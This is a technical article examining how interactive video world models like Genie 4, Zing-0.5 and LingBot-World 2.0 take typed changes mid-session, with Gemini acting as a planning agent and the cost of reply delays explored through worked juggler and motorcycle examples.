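Like LongLive, Zing-0.5 keeps the opening frames in its cache permanently, along with a rolling window of recent ones. It also saves the first latent frame generated after a change of prompt, so that the model can refer back to a frame made under the new prompt. If the change is gradual, this frame may show little of it, such as the first few flakes of a snowfall. The saved frame is replaced at the next change of prompt.

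*Yume1.5* (Mao, Li and colleagues, 2025), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Fudan University, provides less direct evidence about live steering. Its model's text input is divided into an event description of what happens in the scene and an action description of the user's control input. If the user presses the right arrow, the model receives the text "Camera turns right". The system encodes these short action texts in advance and switches between them as the user moves.

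As described, Yume1.5 encodes the event description only at the start of generation, then changes only the action description throughout the session. Mao and colleagues list "text-based event editing" among the system's functions, but they do not describe a user typing a new event in the middle of a walk.

A video model may need special preparation for events because captions of ordinary walking videos mostly describe the place. Mao and colleagues therefore used a model to write new captions about what happens, such as people moving aside to avoid a street sprinkler. They also asked volunteers to describe events from daily life, science fiction, fantasy and the weather. They used a video generator to turn these descriptions into 10,000 clips, then kept 4,000 that matched the text.

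Yume1.5 compresses earlier frames and feeds them back into the network instead of using a KV cache. Recent frames keep more detail than old ones. This should reduce the influence of the old text, although the direction of earlier movement can still interfere with a new instruction. When Mao and colleagues used a simpler form of compression, the score for following walking and camera instructions fell from 0.836 to 0.767. They suggest that the full version reduces the influence of earlier motion on the next frames. Pressing right after turning left creates much the same conflict as typing "snow" under a clear sky.

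Yume1.5 also uses distillation, training the fast model to continue from its own output. In 30-second tests, the distilled version scored 0.601 for image quality in the last five seconds, against 0.542 for the version without this training. It used 4 denoising steps instead of 20.

| System | Earlier frames when the text changes | Keyboard control | Speed and hardware | Evidence for text changes |
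|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongLive | stored states recomputed with the new text | no | 20.7 frames per second at 832×480 on one H100 | measured text match and consistency |
| DreamForge-World | stored states recomputed with the new text | yes | 14–15 frames per second at 832×480 on one RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card | demonstration |
| Zing-0.5 | stored states kept | yes | 24 frames per second at 832×480 on one RTX 5090, a newer consumer card | demonstrations |
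| Yume1.5 | compressed frames, with no stored states | yes | 12 frames per second at 540p on one A100, an older data-centre chip | no measured results for events |

LongLive, the only system without keyboard control, is also the only one with measured results for text changes. Zing-0.5's demonstrations include a rainbow over a city and a flying mount that breathes fire, both prompted by text during keyboard control. They show that text prompts and keyboard control can work together, but not how often they do. Zing-0.5's score of 81.0 out of 100 on WBench, a test of world models, covers only navigation. Yume1.5's score of 0.836 likewise measures whether the camera and the walker move in the right direction.

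### The wait for the next block

Even a model that follows new text perfectly cannot apply it to a block it has already started. At 24 frames per second, a 12-frame block lasts half a second, so a new prompt can wait up to half a second for the next block to start. If prompts arrive at random moments, the average wait is a quarter of a second.

Computing time adds to the delay. A system that only just keeps up with playback needs about half a second to compute 12 frames, so in the worst case the first frame that reflects the new text would be ready about a second after the prompt reached the server. Sending the video back to the user adds more.

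Zing-0.5 generates video in blocks of four latent frames, which become 16 ordinary frames. At its top measured speed of 24.63 frames per second, the model computes a block in 0.65 seconds. If the server works on one block at a time, the first frame that reflects a new prompt is ready 0.65 to 1.3 seconds after the prompt arrives, not counting network and playback delays. That frame may show only the rider's hand starting to move, and the umbrella may not be open until a second or two later.

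With shorter blocks, the video responds to new text sooner, but generation can waste computing power. Yang and colleagues list two versions of Self-Forcing with almost the same quality. The version that generates several latent frames together reaches 17.0 frames per second, while the one that generates them one at a time reaches 8.9.

Google has not disclosed Genie 4's block length. Heise's *Like 2021 with LLMs*, which quotes Google researcher Jack Parker-Holder, describes an earlier Genie model as generating "frame by frame". If Genie 4 also generates one ordinary frame at a time, the wait for the next block is at most 42 milliseconds. If "frame" means a latent frame that covers four ordinary ones, as in Zing-0.5, the wait is at most about 167 milliseconds.

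The response times that 凤凰网 reported for Genie 4 also suggest that its blocks are fairly short. Key presses take about 0.2 to 0.5 seconds to have an effect. If the model accepts control input only between blocks, key presses must wait for the next block, and blocks much longer than 12 frames would make some of them take more than 0.5 seconds. Typed changes take one to two seconds, at least half a second more than key presses. Block length cannot explain this difference if key presses and text enter at the same points. The extra time could come from checking the text, interpreting it with Gemini, or waiting for a gradual change to become visible.

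### Interleaved text captions

In a robotics experiment, Gemini 4 Argon, one of Google's Gemini models, divides a task into steps and sends Genie 4 new text as the scene develops, so the full sequence of events does not have to be set in advance. Leiphone calls this method "Interleaved Text Captions". Its article is in Chinese but prints the phrase in English, which suggests that the phrase comes from Google.

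Google DeepMind's model page describes the same arrangement without using the word "interleaved". Argon passes its steps to the world model as "text captions" while the simulation runs. This confirms that the text condition can change while Genie 4 is generating. But the passage is about an early robotics experiment, and Google does not say whether a sentence that a subscriber types reaches the model in the same way.

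"Interleaved" could mean that captions arrive between stretches of video, as prompts do in Zing-0.5. It could also mean that the system puts captions and frames in one sequence, with each caption next to the frames it applies to. The model could then use earlier captions as a record of what has happened. It would still have to learn that "the robot picks up the piece" describes a finished step once "the robot puts the piece down" follows it.

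Leiphone points out that Google has not disclosed what form of attention, caching or merging it uses to bring the captions into the network. Genie 4 could recompute its stored states, as LongLive does, or keep them, as Zing-0.5 does, or use a method that none of the open systems uses.

With any method, each caption has to change some things and preserve others. Leiphone discusses a demonstration in which a simulated Apollo humanoid robot plays draughts. Once the robot has grasped a piece, the next caption is an instruction to move it to another square. The arm and that piece have to move, while the other pieces stay where they are. The grip also has to continue from the previous step; otherwise the piece would slip from the hand or jump to its new square.

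Google has published more detail about prompts for a different model, the video model Gemini Omni. *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics* (Rao, 2026) describes Argon steering robot hands in Omni to arrange Scrabble tiles into the word "ARGON". Argon writes each action with a timestamp, looks at frames from the result and then writes the next prompt. Rao's example took 33 steps.

Rao instructs Argon to request one simple movement at a time and to state which parts of the table become empty after an object moves. The second instruction probably counteracts the influence of earlier frames, which show a tile in its original place. After moving the tile, the model may also draw it in its old position, and a statement such as "The left side of the table is now empty" makes that less likely. Google has not said whether the captions that Argon sends to Genie 4 contain timestamps or such statements.

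## How Gemini plans, watches and revises events

A single sentence can start a snowfall, but making the magician's peacock vanish takes several actions in a fixed order. If one text described the whole trick, it would mention the empty box while the peacock was still standing in it, and Genie 4 might skip to the ending. The guiding agent therefore has to send the text in instalments.

### The loop that Google reports

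Gangwar identifies the guiding agent as Gemini 3.8 Flash. It breaks a prompt's main goal into smaller steps, watches the scene continuously as Genie 4 generates it, and adjusts the steps if the user asks for something unplanned. Popular AI (2026), in *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through*, adds that Gemini checks whether Genie 4 has completed each step. These reports describe Google's own announcement, so their agreement doesn't show that anyone has tested its claims.

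Put together, they give this loop:

1. The user types a goal.
2. Gemini 3.8 Flash splits the goal into steps.
3. It sends the current step to Genie 4.
4. Genie 4 generates the next stretch of video from that step, the earlier frames and the user's control input.
5. Gemini 3.8 Flash looks at the new frames and judges whether the step is done.
6. If it is done, Gemini sends the next step. If not, Gemini waits, repeats the step or words it differently.
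7. If the user types something unplanned, Gemini revises the steps that remain.

Two details in this list are inferences. The first is that steps are sent as text captions. Google says this only about its robot experiment with another model, Gemini 4 Argon, though text is the obvious format here too. The second is the set of options for an unfinished step, which is a guess. Leiphone expects the agent to spot a failure in the picture and change its plan, but Google has not described how it does so.

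In the notation used earlier, the guiding agent chooses the text condition:

$$c_t = G(g,\; u_{\le t},\; x_{<t})$$

- $G$ is the guiding agent.
- $g$ is the user's goal.
- $u_{\le t}$ is everything the user has typed up to step $t$.
- $x_{<t}$ stands for the frames generated so far.

The last term makes this a loop, because the frames influence the text and the text influences the next frames. A script on a timer would lack this term, so it would have the magician uncover the box after ten seconds even if the cloth had slipped to the floor. In practice, $c_t$ would stay the same over many frames until the agent changed it. The equation is shorthand for what the reports describe, and Google has not published it.

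Google DeepMind presents this ability under the heading "Direct complex events" but does not define a complex event. One of its examples is a robot arm that drips liquid into a laboratory plate and sets off tiny electric sparks. In another, the user holds a wand in a room full of porcelain animals. The opening prompt requires the animals to stay frozen, so later text has to override that rule before the wand can bring a porcelain dog to life.

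#### Keeping track of the plan

The agent also needs to track the plan's progress. Leiphone suggests giving each step a status, such as in progress, completed, failed or awaiting confirmation, and changing it only when the evidence is strong enough. If a passer-by blocked the view of the box, for example, the agent could mark the step "awaiting confirmation" and keep watching before deciding whether the bird had gone.

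Frames make a poor long-term record because they eventually drop out of the rolling window. Leiphone therefore proposes a separate log of objects, events, times and results. The log could record that the magician put a key in his pocket 40 seconds ago, even if no remaining frame shows it.

The log and the picture can differ. In Leiphone's example, the log lists a door as closed, but the model draws it open when it comes back into view. Someone may have opened it since, the log may be out of date, or the picture may have drifted. The agent could send "the door is closed" to make the picture match the log, or accept the open door and change the plan. Google has not disclosed whether Gemini 3.8 Flash keeps a log or uses statuses of this kind.

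### An example: rain during a street performance

The plan below is an illustration with invented wording. Suppose the opening prompt describes a juggler in a town square at dusk, with a half-circle of spectators. He has a case of torches, a burning brazier, a bucket of water and an upturned hat beside him, and a café with an awning behind him. The user types "the juggler performs a fire act and the crowd pays him".

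| Step | Text for Genie 4 | What the frames should show before the next step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The juggler takes three torches from the case | three torches in his hands |
| 2 | He lights the torches at the brazier | a flame on each torch |
| 3 | He juggles the burning torches | several throws and catches |
| 4 | He catches the torches and puts them out in the bucket | no flames and empty hands |
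| 5 | He bows, and spectators drop coins into the hat | a bow, then coins in the hat |

The user's sentence doesn't mention the torches, brazier or bucket, so Gemini has to identify them in the picture. Otherwise, its plan might include objects that aren't there, and Genie 4 would have to generate them.

Suppose the juggler takes only two torches in step 1. Gemini could send "he takes one more torch from the case", or it could change the plan to two torches. Either would satisfy the user, who never asked for three. If the user had typed "three torches", only the first option would satisfy the request.

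During step 3, the user types "it starts to rain". The user has already seen the juggler light the torches, so the revised plan has to start with burning torches in the air. He needs to catch them before he can do anything else. Leiphone makes a similar point about a robot arm that has already picked something up. If it is told to grab a different object, it must first deal with the one it is holding.

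A sensible revision would keep the user's goal and change how the juggler reaches it:

- Rain falls on the square, and the juggler catches the torches as their flames go out.
- The spectators hurry under the café awning, and he follows them with the hat.
- He bows under the awning, and they drop coins into the hat.

The rain has put the torches out, so the plan no longer needs the bucket. If Gemini had replaced the current step with only "it starts to rain", Genie 4 would have had no instruction about the juggler, and only the earlier frames would have kept him performing. If Gemini had left the plan unchanged, the crowd might have stood applauding in the downpour without reacting to it.

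Gemini also has to guess what the user wants when it revises the event. Some people would type that sentence to ruin the performance, and others to see firelight reflected on wet cobbles. "It starts to rain, but he carries on" would leave Gemini less to guess.

A key press can also disrupt the plan. If the user walks round a corner during step 4, the juggler is no longer on screen and Gemini can't see whether he has put out the torches. Genie 4 isn't drawing him either, so his bow would exist only in the text. The agent could pause the act until the user returns or continue it off screen. Gangwar mentions revisions only for typed requests, so it is unclear what Gemini 3.8 Flash does here.

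Plans also have to be short, because a Genie 4 world holds up well for a minute. At eight seconds a step, the original act takes 40 seconds and the revised one takes 48.

### Which Gemini model does what

*Meet Google DeepMind's Genie 4* (gen-ai.news, 2026) describes Gemini 3.8 Flash as a planning model inside the simulation loop. This matches the other reports, in which Genie 4 generates the world and Flash guides it. A day earlier, the same site's *Google's next Genie AI model generates more realistic experiences* (2026) said that Genie 4 "runs on Gemini 3.8 Flash under the hood", which suggests instead that Flash produces the pictures.

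Google attaches the Gemini name to several jobs around Genie 4:

| Model or agent | When it works | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Omni | not disclosed | anchors appearance and behaviour in the real world |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | during the session | plans complex events, watches them and revises the plan |
| Project Genie agent | before the session | helps the user build a world |
| Gemini models the user brings in | during the session | suggest moves or trigger events |
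| Gemini 4 Argon | during a robot experiment | writes the steps of the robot's task |

The Project Genie agent works on material for a world that does not exist yet, so it has no running world to watch, and the user can reject a bad suggestion before anything depends on it. A model that the user brings into a session helps decide what should happen, for example by suggesting that the juggler climb onto a barrel. Once there is a goal, the guiding agent works out how to reach it. One Gemini model could both suggest goals and plan how to reach them, but a poor suggestion is a different failure from a poorly executed plan.

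Google DeepMind also credits Gemini models other than Omni with helping to maintain "a simulation's coherence and continuity". *Google Deepmind's Genie 4 puts a modern spin on agent designs that predate LLMs* (2026), a gen-ai.news summary of an article in The Decoder, goes further and describes Gemini's reasoning as keeping the simulation from drifting or contradicting itself. An agent that works through text could do this only indirectly. It can't repair a frame the user has already seen, but if the juggler's red waistcoat turned blue, it could add "his waistcoat is red" to the next step. The claim that Gemini helps is safer, since Google DeepMind warns that drift becomes more noticeable after several complex edits.

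### Whether a simple change goes through Gemini

It is unknown whether "it starts to snow" passes through Gemini or goes straight to Genie 4. Hadsell and colleagues say Gemini models power steering, and do not limit this to complex events. But Google DeepMind's model page mentions Gemini's planning only for complex events, and its passage on changing the weather, moving the camera and adding characters does not mention Gemini.

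Genie 4 could probably handle a simple change without Gemini. Engadget described a similar feature in Genie 3, in which text prompts instructed Genie itself to alter the running world, for instance by adding a herd of deer, and did not mention a Gemini planner. This shows that Genie can take such instructions directly, though Google may no longer work this way.

If simple text goes straight to Genie 4, the user's exact wording matters a great deal, because nothing would use the view of the room to make "a dog by the door" more precise. Nothing would check that the dog had appeared either, so if the change failed, the user would have to notice and type it again. Google's advice to ask for one clear change at a time would fit this arrangement.

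If all text goes through Gemini, Gemini could identify two doors in the current frame and choose the one nearer the camera. It could add that the cat on the sofa stays where it is, and try again if the requested dog did not appear. But it could also misread a sentence that Genie 4 would have followed correctly, and the extra processing would take time. A failed change would also be weaker evidence about Genie 4, because Gemini's rewriting could have caused the failure.

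Google could also sort the prompts, sending simple ones directly to Genie 4 and complex ones to Gemini. The sorting would have to depend on what is happening in the scene. "It starts to rain" is a simple request in an empty field, but in the middle of the fire act it disrupts a plan. Gemini would then need to receive the prompt, or at least notice the rain in the frames.

Users could look for signs of rewriting by typing "as many ducks as a tricycle has wheels swim in" in some sessions and "three ducks swim in" in others. If both produced three ducks about equally often, a language model would probably have interpreted the riddle. The test wouldn't be conclusive, because Genie 4's own text encoder might be able to work out the number.

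### An open system with a director

In at least one open system, LingBot-World 2.0, even a typed change as simple as a snowstorm goes through a vision-language model, which takes both pictures and text as input. *Infinite Worlds with Versatile Interactions* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents the system, the successor to the LingBot-World model that Robbyant released in January. Acting as the "director", the vision-language model analyses the current scene, works out what should follow from the user's request and writes an "event proposal". The video model then turns the proposal into frames.

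The director handles global changes, such as nightfall or a festival, and local ones, such as a flock of birds. For a local change, it chooses the most plausible place and moment for the newcomers to enter. This would determine how the woman gets into the rowboat, which the typed sentence doesn't specify.

Users can also choose from events the director proposes. The interface shows two character actions and two changes to the surroundings, each assigned to a key, and updates them to suit the scene. Users can assign their own events to the number keys. In one example, a user controlling an eagle above the clouds has prepared a steep dive, an approaching storm and a sharp turn.

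For more precise control, the director identifies objects and suggests what the user could do with them, such as pushing a door or rotating a football. SAM, a model that picks out objects in video, tracks each one from block to block. The user can select the object directly, so they don't have to describe which door to open.

The paper's introduction uses "pilot" for an agent that reads the scene and decides what the character should do next, but the detailed description uses it for the video model. The system could therefore contain two decision-making agents or only one, which makes it hard to tell how much of the character's behaviour the system can plan by itself.

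#### How the video model receives the director's text

With control input and text written separately, as before, the model that Gao and colleagues describe generates each block according to this probability:

$$p(x_t \mid x_{<t},\; a_1,\dots,a_t,\; c_1,\dots,c_t)$$

The model can use every camera movement and text up to the current step. When it generates a block, its cross-attention layers use a permanent description of the background and the texts for that block and all earlier ones.

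New text is therefore added to the old text, whereas Zing-0.5 replaces the old text with the new. In the juggler's square, the model could still draw on the earlier line "he lights the torches" after the rain had put them out. Keeping the old text gives the model a record of what has happened, but it must learn that the later text describes the present.

The training captions prepare the model for this. Gao and colleagues divided each video into short stretches and tracked several things separately, including movement, interactions and changes in the surroundings. A caption can then describe rain that starts halfway through a juggling act as a separate event. They also removed wording that revealed what would happen next. A guiding agent that sends one step at a time follows the same principle, because the model should not receive "he uncovers the empty box" while the peacock is still there.

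The model also relied too heavily on the context as it grew, and picture quality fell. To address this, Gao and colleagues added a second kind of training example, in which all the frames could draw on one another and a single text described the entire video. Two rounds of distillation then produced a version fast enough for live use.

#### What the experiments show

The main model has 14 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, and a smaller version with 1.3 billion runs on a single graphics chip. Gao and colleagues report 720p video at 60 frames per second, but those figures describe the video after a separate program has enlarged the generated frames and added new ones between them. The extra frames make movement smoother but do not make the model respond to new text sooner.

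In the longest test, the system ran for 60 minutes without a visible loss of quality. The session covered 20 scenarios, an average of three minutes each, so it does not show that one scene can last an hour. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the model lacks long-term memory. When the user returns to a place that has left the context, the model usually generates it from scratch. Characters can also change gradually, and solid objects sometimes pass through one another.

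The comparisons with Genie 3 and other systems consist of sample frames and general ratings. One table rates the range of events in Genie 3 as "few" and in LingBot-World 2.0 as "infinite", but "infinite" describes open-ended text input rather than how many events succeed. The paper does not measure the director, so it has no figures for how often the chosen entry point makes sense, how often the video follows the proposal, or whether the results are better than with the user's original text.

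The director also does less than Google claims for Gemini 3.8 Flash. It can fit rain into a scene and infer that people will run for shelter, but Gao and colleagues do not describe it dividing a typed goal into ordered steps or checking that steps like Genie's have finished. Their system is good evidence that a vision-language model can act as an intermediary between the user and a running world, but it provides little evidence about whether such a model can complete a five-step plan.

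### The comparison with older agent designs

The Decoder's headline describes Genie 4 as a modern version of agent designs older than large language models. gen-ai.news traces these designs to world models in reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards.

A well-known early example is Dyna, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton introduced around 1990. A Dyna agent learns a model that predicts the results of its actions, then plans with it, which the survey *World Models* describes as "trying things in its head". The agent needs less real experience this way, but it can also pick up the model's errors. The survey covers 26 papers on this idea, from Dyna to Genie 3.

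Dreamer 4, a recent descendant, learned to play Minecraft by practising inside a world model. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* describes it as the first agent to obtain diamonds in the game using only recorded data. Obtaining diamonds takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. After this training, the researchers tested the agent in the real game.

Like Dyna and Dreamer 4, Genie 4 has a learned world model and a separate agent. But Dyna and Dreamer 4 use the world model for practice, while a Genie 4 user is inside the generated world. To plan like Dyna, Gemini would need to have Genie 4 generate several versions of the rainy performance without showing them to the user, then choose the best one to show. Google has not reported anything like this, and generating three versions would require three times as much generation while the user waited. Google also has not reported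 that Gemini learns from one event to the next.

The comparison with Dyna works better for another use of Genie 4, training agents. Google DeepMind hopes that agents such as SIMA, its agent for virtual worlds, will learn new skills in generated environments. An agent would train in the world model and could then apply those skills elsewhere.

The plan-and-check loop has a closer ancestor in Shakey, a robot that the Stanford Research Institute developed between 1966 and 1972. Its STRIPS program planned a sequence of actions, and its PLANEX program monitored the results and could repeat a failed action or skip one that was no longer necessary. Shakey's planner had an explicit list of facts, such as which room a box was in, and rules for how each action changed them. Gemini has to judge the state of the scene from pictures. Besides directing a character, its text can change the weather or bring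 in a crowd, which Shakey could not do.

That power makes the guiding agent more like the drama manager in *Façade*, an interactive play that Michael Mateas and Andrew Stern released in 2005. The player visits a quarrelling couple and can type anything to them. The drama manager chooses the next short piece of the story based on what has happened so far, so an unexpected remark can change the plot. Mateas and Stern had to write those pieces in advance, whereas Gemini can write a new step when the user asks for rain. The Decoder's headline is therefore fair, although Shakey and *Façade* are better precedents for the guiding agent than Dyna.

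## How Gemini can reason while the world keeps running

The equation for the guiding agent treated Gemini's reply as instant. In practice, Gemini has to receive a frame, work out what is happening and write the next step, which may take a second or more. Genie 4 has to deliver a frame every 42 milliseconds in the meantime. If a reply takes as long as $\delta$ steps of video, the text condition depends on an older scene:

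$$c_t = G(g,\; u_{\le t-\delta},\; x_{<t-\delta})$$

As before, $G$ is the guiding agent, $g$ the user's goal, $u$ what the user has typed and $x$ the video. A larger $\delta$ raises the risk of a stale instruction, one based on a view of the scene that is out of date by the time the instruction arrives.

### Waiting for the reply or running both models at once

The system could avoid stale instructions by stopping the world until Gemini answers. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (Schneider, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) calls a world that waits like this "synchronous". Language models usually learn to act in such worlds. For example, a half-written program doesn't change while the model thinks about the next line.

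In a Genie world, the juggler's torches would hang in the air during every check. If each of the five steps in his act ended with a 1.5-second check, the picture would freeze for a total of 7.5 seconds in a 40-second act. Genie 4 couldn't hide these pauses by sending video in advance, because each frame depends on the user's key presses.

Alternatively, both models can run at once. Genie 4 keeps generating from the last text it received while Gemini reasons about a frame the user has already seen. Leiphone suggests borrowing this arrangement from hierarchical control, in which a fast process runs all the time and a slower one changes the fast one's goal when something important happens.

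A late reply from Gemini often does no harm. Snow that starts 1.5 seconds late still looks right. In the fire act, the juggler might stand idle for a moment with three burning torches, or light a fourth because Genie 4 is still following "he lights the torches". A delay matters more when the scene changes faster than Gemini can reply.

### A motorcycle and a red light

Leiphone gives the example of a virtual motorcycle approaching a junction. Gemini sees a red light and sends an instruction to slow down, but the motorcycle keeps moving while the instruction is on its way. Leiphone's example has no figures, so suppose that the reply takes 1.5 seconds and the motorcycle travels at 15 metres a second, or 54 kilometres an hour:

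$$24 \times 1.5 = 36 \text{ frames} \qquad\qquad 15 \times 1.5 = 22.5 \text{ metres}$$

A real motorcycle braking hard, slowing by 7 metres per second every second, needs about 16 metres to stop from this speed. If the reply were instant, the motorcycle could stop before the line from any of the distances below.

| Distance to the stop line in the frame Gemini read | Position when the instruction arrives | Where the motorcycle stops |
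|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 27.5 m before the line | about 11 m before the line |
| 30 m | 7.5 m before the line | about 9 m past the line |
| 20 m | 2.5 m past the line | about 19 m past the line |

In the last two cases, Gemini reads the scene correctly but still sends a bad instruction. A motorcycle that has already crossed the line should usually clear the junction, but the order to brake leaves it in front of the crossing traffic. The light might also have turned green during the delay.

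The full delay is longer than Gemini's thinking time. If Gemini checked the scene once a second, the light could be red for almost a second before Gemini detected it, adding as much as 15 metres to the distance travelled. The instruction then has to wait for the next block of video.

However, Genie 4 isn't constrained by real braking distances. If the text requires the motorcycle to stop at a line 7.5 metres away, the model may generate an impossibly sudden stop or shift the line. A user might mistake the effect of a late instruction for poor physics.

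### Ways to handle a late instruction

Leiphone proposes labeling each instruction with the time of the observation it was based on. This timestamp would show, for example, that the order to brake was based on a frame from 36 frames earlier. The timestamp does nothing by itself, but the system needs it to determine whether the order is still useful. Argon's timestamps in Rao's Scrabble example instead mark when actions occur in a video.

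An instruction could also include a condition, such as "brake only if the motorcycle is at least 16 metres from the line". Something faster than Gemini would have to check the condition against the latest frame. Genie 4 might not do this reliably, because mentioning braking could make braking more likely whether or not the condition holds.

The system could discard instructions that have expired. Tying the expiry to the event works better than setting a fixed time limit. From 50 metres away, the motorcycle has to start braking within about 2.3 seconds, so a reply that takes 1.5 seconds is still in time. A fixed limit of one second would reject every such reply, and the agent would never influence the scene. After discarding an instruction, the system also needs a fallback, which in Genie 4 would presumably be the previous text.

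Planning ahead reduces the delay. While the juggler takes his torches from the case, Gemini can write the text for lighting them, and then it only has to decide when to send it. For the motorcycle, Gemini could prepare one text for a red light and another for a green one. It could also estimate where the motorcycle will be when the reply arrives. But if the estimated speed were off by 2 metres a second, the estimated position would be off by 3 metres after 1.5 seconds, and Gemini can't know in advance which key the user will press.

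Some actions can't stop halfway without looking wrong, so Leiphone suggests marking points at which a new instruction may interrupt an action. The juggler could change course after catching a torch but not while all three are in the air. Waiting for such a point delays the instruction further, so the system should check that the instruction's condition still holds before carrying it out. Leiphone also mentions queues and priorities, which would let an instruction to avoid a collision run before an earlier one to wave at the crowd.

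Google's own account supports only one of these remedies, planning ahead, and only partly. In Google DeepMind's robot experiment, Argon makes a plan with several steps, so later steps can be ready before Genie 4 needs them. Google has not reported that Gemini predicts how far the scene will move during its own delay. Leiphone proposed the time stamps, conditions, expiry checks and interruption points.

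### Pairing a fast model with a slow one

*Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) measured how much delay hurts an agent's performance in three simple games that continue whether or not the agent has chosen an action. In Freeway, the agent crosses a road full of cars. In Snake, it collects apples that soon disappear, and in Overcooked, it prepares soup with a partner who acts independently. If the agent misses a turn, the game applies a default action, such as continuing in the same direction.

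Wen and colleagues measured time by the number of tokens that the language model wrote. They compared three agents:

- The reactive agent chooses a move at every turn, with little reasoning.
- The planning agent reasons for as long as it needs and then carries out a series of moves.
- AgileThinker runs a planning model and a reactive model in parallel. Near the end of each turn, the reactive model reads the latest state of the game and the planner's unfinished reasoning, then chooses a move.

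When the time for each turn fell from 32,000 tokens to 4,000, the planning agent's average score dropped from 0.92 to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, while AgileThinker's fell from 0.90 to 0.58. In one game of Snake, the planning agent ran into a wall because the snake kept moving while the agent reasoned, so its plan started from the wrong square. The reactive agent acted in time, but its score fell from 0.89 to 0.15 as the games became harder. AgileThinker's fell from 0.88 to 0.50.

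A further test used real time, with one turn every six minutes:

| Agent | Freeway | Snake | Overcooked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive agent | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| Planning agent | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| AgileThinker | 0.88 | 0.45 | 0.89 |

A single turn in this test lasted longer than an entire Genie 4 session. The DeepSeek models took about 0.047 seconds per token, so a reply in 1.5 seconds could contain only about 32 tokens, which is enough for a short instruction but almost no reasoning. Gemini 3.8 Flash may be much faster, but it also has to interpret pictures, whereas Wen and colleagues gave their agents the exact positions of everything in the game.

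When Wen and colleagues forced the planning model to stop reasoning at a token limit, it scored 0.01, against 0.39 for the reactive model, because it usually hadn't reached a useful action. They also tried something close to a condition for use, in which the planning model wrote a program that chose each move from the latest state of the game. This helped in Freeway, where a simple rule is enough, but did worse than directly planned moves in the other two games.

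AgileThinker's two models both choose what the player should do, so the fast one can correct the slow one. In Google's system, the fast model is Genie 4, which generates the world rather than choosing the player's actions. It may still make a vehicle behave sensibly when Gemini's reply is late, because a model trained on ordinary traffic footage has probably learned that vehicles stop at red lights. But it can't infer from that footage that the user's goal requires this rider to run the light.

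#### Robot controllers

Robots face the same problem, because an arm needs new commands far more often than a large model can produce them. Helix, which the robotics company Figure announced in February 2025 for its humanoid robots, has a slow part that interprets the camera images and the spoken or written request seven to nine times a second. A much smaller fast part sends commands to the upper body 200 times a second, more than 20 for each update from the slow part. Nvidia's GR00T N1, released a month later, has a similar design, with a slow part that runs 10 times a second and a fast part that runs 120 times a second.

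The slow part of Helix sends the fast part a list of numbers, which takes less time than writing a sentence. The updates are at most about 0.14 seconds apart, and the motorcycle would travel only 2 metres in that time. During training, Figure gave the slow part older images than the fast part, with a gap that matches the delay on the real robot, so the fast part learned to act on slightly outdated guidance. Figure supported the design with demonstrations, which don't show how much this training contributed.

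The same idea could help Genie 4. If its training included captions that arrived a second or two late, it might learn to fit them to the current picture. For example, it might let a motorcycle that had already passed the line clear the junction before stopping. Google has not said whether it trained Genie 4 this way.

### Training a model to reason against the clock

Schneider and colleagues taught a single model when to think and when to act. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model with 4 billion parameters, on versions of Snake and Frogger, a game about crossing a busy road. During training, the game kept moving while the model reasoned, and each new state of the game entered the model's reasoning as soon as it appeared. The game started at one update every 1,600 tokens and gradually sped up.

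The second part addresses what the paper calls the "stale state problem". An agent that receives no new information until it acts can't detect that a car has moved into its path. If it receives updates while reasoning, it can revise its plan before choosing a move.

The table shows how often three versions of the model won a Frogger task they were not trained on, in which the frog has to cross the road and return to its starting point.

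| Tokens between game updates | Trained in a game that waits | Fixed limit on reasoning | All three parts of the training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 49.2% | 97.2% | 94.6% |
| 200 | 8.0% | 27.8% | 91.8% |
| 100 | 0.3% | 27.3% | 88.3% |
| 50 | 0.0% | 24.2% | 69.3% |

The model trained in a game that waited for each move lost only because the frog was hit while the model was still thinking. The model with a fixed limit on its thinking always acted in time but often made the wrong move. Gemini has the same trade-off between late instructions and hasty ones, and the best balance is probably different for a snowfall than for a road junction.

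Fresh information helped most when the model had time to use it. In Snake, adding new states during reasoning raised the score on familiar tasks from 0.56 to 0.94 at 200 tokens per update, but only from 0.55 to 0.60 at 50 tokens. Gradually increasing the pace then raised the score at 50 tokens to 0.85. So showing Gemini more frames would not be enough if it had too little time to reason about them.

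AgileThinker earned an average of only 18% of the available reward on the unfamiliar tasks. This doesn't overturn the earlier result, because Schneider and colleagues gave AgileThinker a much smaller model and 50 to 400 tokens per update instead of thousands. But the low score suggests that pairing two models is not enough when neither has learned to work under time pressure.

These results come from one small model in two-dimensional games, and Schneider and colleagues measured time in tokens. They note that their gradual training requires controlling the speed of the world, which is impossible in physical surroundings. The speed of a generated world can be controlled, so Google could slow Genie 4 down while Gemini learned to guide it and then raise the speed. Google has not reported doing this.

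### Response time and scheduling in Genie 4

Google DeepMind says that Gemini makes "dynamic plans within changing worlds", and Popular AI reports, citing Google, that Gemini 3.8 Flash watches frames as they come in. Genie 4 also receives captions during rendering. The two models therefore probably run at the same time, though this evidence doesn't rule out short pauses at difficult moments.

On the Genie 4 model page, Google DeepMind does not state how long Gemini takes to reply, how often it looks at the scene, whether the world ever pauses for it, or what happens to an instruction that arrives too late. The shortened demonstration videos can't settle these points, since a cut could have removed a pause.

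凤凰网 reported a delay of one to two seconds for typed changes. If every typed sentence passes through Gemini, the system has roughly two seconds to produce Gemini's first reply, generate the change and send the video. That limit doesn't apply to later checks, when Gemini has to detect without a prompt that a step has finished or failed. These checks may take longer, since judging whether a juggler has put out all his torches can require several seconds of video.

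Users can allow for the delay by asking early. The request "The motorcyclist stops at the next junction" is more likely to work while the junction is far away. An event that begins with a parked motorcycle also gives Gemini time to plan before anything moves.

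## Whether a change lasts and the rest of the scene stays the same

A typed change can appear on time and still vanish a few seconds later, or it can alter parts of the scene that the user never mentioned. Three tests tell these outcomes apart:

- Appearance: the scene shows what the user asked for.
- Return: the change is still there after the user looks away and comes back.
- Preservation: nothing else has changed.

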